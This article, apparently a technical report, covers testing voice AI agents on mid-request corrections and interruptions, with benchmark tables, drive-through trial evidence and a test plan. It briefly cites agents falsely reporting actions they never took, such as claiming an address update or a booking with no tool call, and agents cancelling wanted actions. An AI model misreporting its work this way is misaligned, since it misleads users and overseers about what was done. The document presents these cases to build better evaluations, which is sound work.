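Many of the retail tasks involve ambiguous requests or customers who change their minds, but Ray and colleagues don't score those tasks separately. Their closest test, of conversational behaviour, added interruptions, coughs, short acknowledgements and remarks to other people to the retail tasks and left everything else the same. Scores fell from 71% to 57% for OpenAI's agent and from 45% to 33% for Google's, but rose from 48% to 52% for xAI's. OpenAI's agent ignored only 6% of the sounds and remarks that called for no response. If such sounds and remarks could also cancel a tool call, the agent would abandon many actions that callers still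 wanted.

Checking the database can catch errors that aren't visible in a transcript. In one call, an agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool. But checking only the final state can miss other errors. If an agent books New York, cancels it and then books Boston, the records may end up correct even though the customer has paid a cancellation fee.

### Stopping for a correction and then using it

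*DuplexAct* has no tool calls, but it tests separately whether a model responds at the right moment and whether it then follows through. Other tests tend to combine the two. It includes several kinds of correction. In one, the user asks for a flight to Sydney and ends with "but actually, let's sort out the hotel first." In another, the user interrupts to correct something the model is saying.

| Model | Stops when interrupted | Starts speaking again afterwards | Follows through, of those |
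|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 100% | 77.7% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 100% | 97.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 100% | 91.3% | 84.9% |
| Grok Voice | 100% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

All four commercial models stopped every time they were interrupted, but they resumed and adapted their answer after only between 68% and 78% of interruptions (the product of the last two columns). A developer who tests only whether the agent falls silent would therefore miss most of the remaining failures.

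The last two columns pool corrections with other interruptions, such as requests for more detail. EchoChain and IHBench look more closely at corrections users make while the agent is replying.

### What operators report

Drive-through restaurants are a natural source of field evidence because customers order aloud, in noise, and often change their minds. The public figures are discouraging but not very specific. In December 2023, Bloomberg reported that Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering software to restaurant chains, had disclosed that off-site workers helped with more than 70% of customer interactions. McDonald's ended a trial of automated ordering with IBM at more than 100 restaurants in 2024.

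Neither case shows how often corrections caused the problems, and both involve old systems. An order can also be wrong without needing human help, if the customer doesn't notice the mistake until later. To measure how often corrections lead to wrong orders, a restaurant would have to compare recordings of what customers finally asked for with what the kitchen received.

More recent figures from operators tend to come from vendors' announcements. OpenAI quotes the property company Zillow as saying that GPT-Realtime-2 raised its call success rate on its hardest test from 69% to 95%, after Zillow optimised its prompts. The test is Zillow's own, and the figure doesn't measure self-corrections separately.

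### A test plan

A developer could combine the best features of these tests by using human recordings, tools that take time to run, a user who can answer questions, and a record of everything the agent does. They would first write several versions of each request that differ only in the correction.

| Version | What the user says | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Book me a flight to Boston" | One ticket to Boston |
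| Corrected | "Book me a flight to New York, no, Boston" | One ticket to Boston |
| No editing term | "Book me a flight to New York, to Boston" | One ticket to Boston |
| Old value comes last | "Book me a flight to Boston, not New York" | One ticket to Boston |
| Two requests | "Book New York for me and Boston for my daughter" | One ticket to each city |
| Remark to someone else | "Book me a flight to Boston", then "No, put that down" to a child | One ticket to Boston |

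The same people should record every version, and the agent should have the same tools each time. The difference between the plain and corrected pass rates then shows how much the correction hurts performance. If the two versions give different results in about a fifth of the pairs, 300 pairs would measure that difference to within about five percentage points. The speakers should include people who stutter and people with a range of accents, since varied accents cut xAI's retail score by 18 points in the tests by Ray and colleagues.

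Detecting rare but expensive mistakes takes more trials. If an agent buys no wrong tickets in 17 attempts, its true error rate could still be as high as 16%. After 300 attempts without a wrong purchase, the upper limit is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. Repeated runs of one recording don't count as separate attempts, because they have the same voice and wording.

#### Placing corrections around the commit point

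The second step is to vary when the correction comes. The test software should monitor the tool and play the correction when the call reaches a chosen stage, rather than at a fixed time in the recording, because each agent starts its calls at a different moment. Similarly, the simulator in *DuplexAct* plays a recorded interruption once the model's spoken reply reaches a suitable point.

Suppose a simulated airline can cancel a booking for four seconds after the agent submits it.

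| When the user says "no, Boston" | What a good agent does |
|---|---|
| While the booking is only a draft | Deletes the draft and prepares a booking to Boston |
| One second after submission | Cancels New York, waits for the airline's acknowledgement, then books Boston |
| A tenth of a second before the deadline | Tries to cancel, and doesn't report success until the airline confirms it |
| A tenth of a second after the deadline | Reports that the New York booking went through, and looks for a way to undo it |
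| After the agent has reported the booking | The same, without buying a second ticket before the user agrees |

In the third row, even a perfect agent may be too late, because the user needs longer than a tenth of a second to say "no, Boston". The test should therefore record when "no" began and when "Boston" ended. It can then separate agents that reacted slowly from those that could not have reacted in time, and check whether the latter should have submitted the booking so soon.

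The test should also vary the pause before the correction, for example from 0.2 to 2 seconds, to show whether an agent fails because it ended the turn too early or because it misunderstood the words. Some runs should delay or omit the airline's acknowledgement, so that the agent has to deal with a booking whose status is unknown.

#### Counting false alarms

An agent could avoid every wrong ticket by cancelling whenever it hears a sound, so the test needs plenty of requests that the user never changes. In these, the user might cough, say "mm-hm", talk to a child or ask for a sandwich with "no onions". The developer should count how many wanted actions the agent cancels and how many needless questions it asks.

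Mistaken cancellations can outnumber the errors the developer set out to prevent. Suppose 125 of 1,000 bookings contain a correction, and the agent uses the old value in 4% of those and mistakenly cancels 2% of the rest. These invented rates would produce 5 wrong tickets and about 18 lost bookings. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

#### Scoring everything the agent changed

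The last step is to score all the effects of the request, including any the agent later reversed. The table compares four ways to score the corrected request for Boston.

| What the agent does | Reply only | Exact calls | Final records | All effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches New York, then Boston, and books Boston | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Books New York, cancels it for a $50 fee, then books Boston | Pass | Fail | May pass | Fail: $50 lost |
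| Books Boston but emails Sam the New York flight times | Pass | Fail | May pass | Fail: wrong email |
| Books nothing but says it has booked Boston | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail: false report |

Only the last column separates a harmless early search from a serious mistake. Filling it in requires the simulated tools to log every request they receive, including the ones the agent later cancels. The log should also show what information each outside service received from discarded searches. Ordinary code can compare names, dates and amounts with the correct values, and it should require payments to match exactly, without a 5% margin. A language model is more useful for checking whether the agent's report to the user matches the log.

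The developer should report wrong actions, false cancellations, completed requests, needless questions and waiting time separately. If a single score combined them, an agent like the one that made a call in only 10.3% of sessions could look safe because it seldom did anything.
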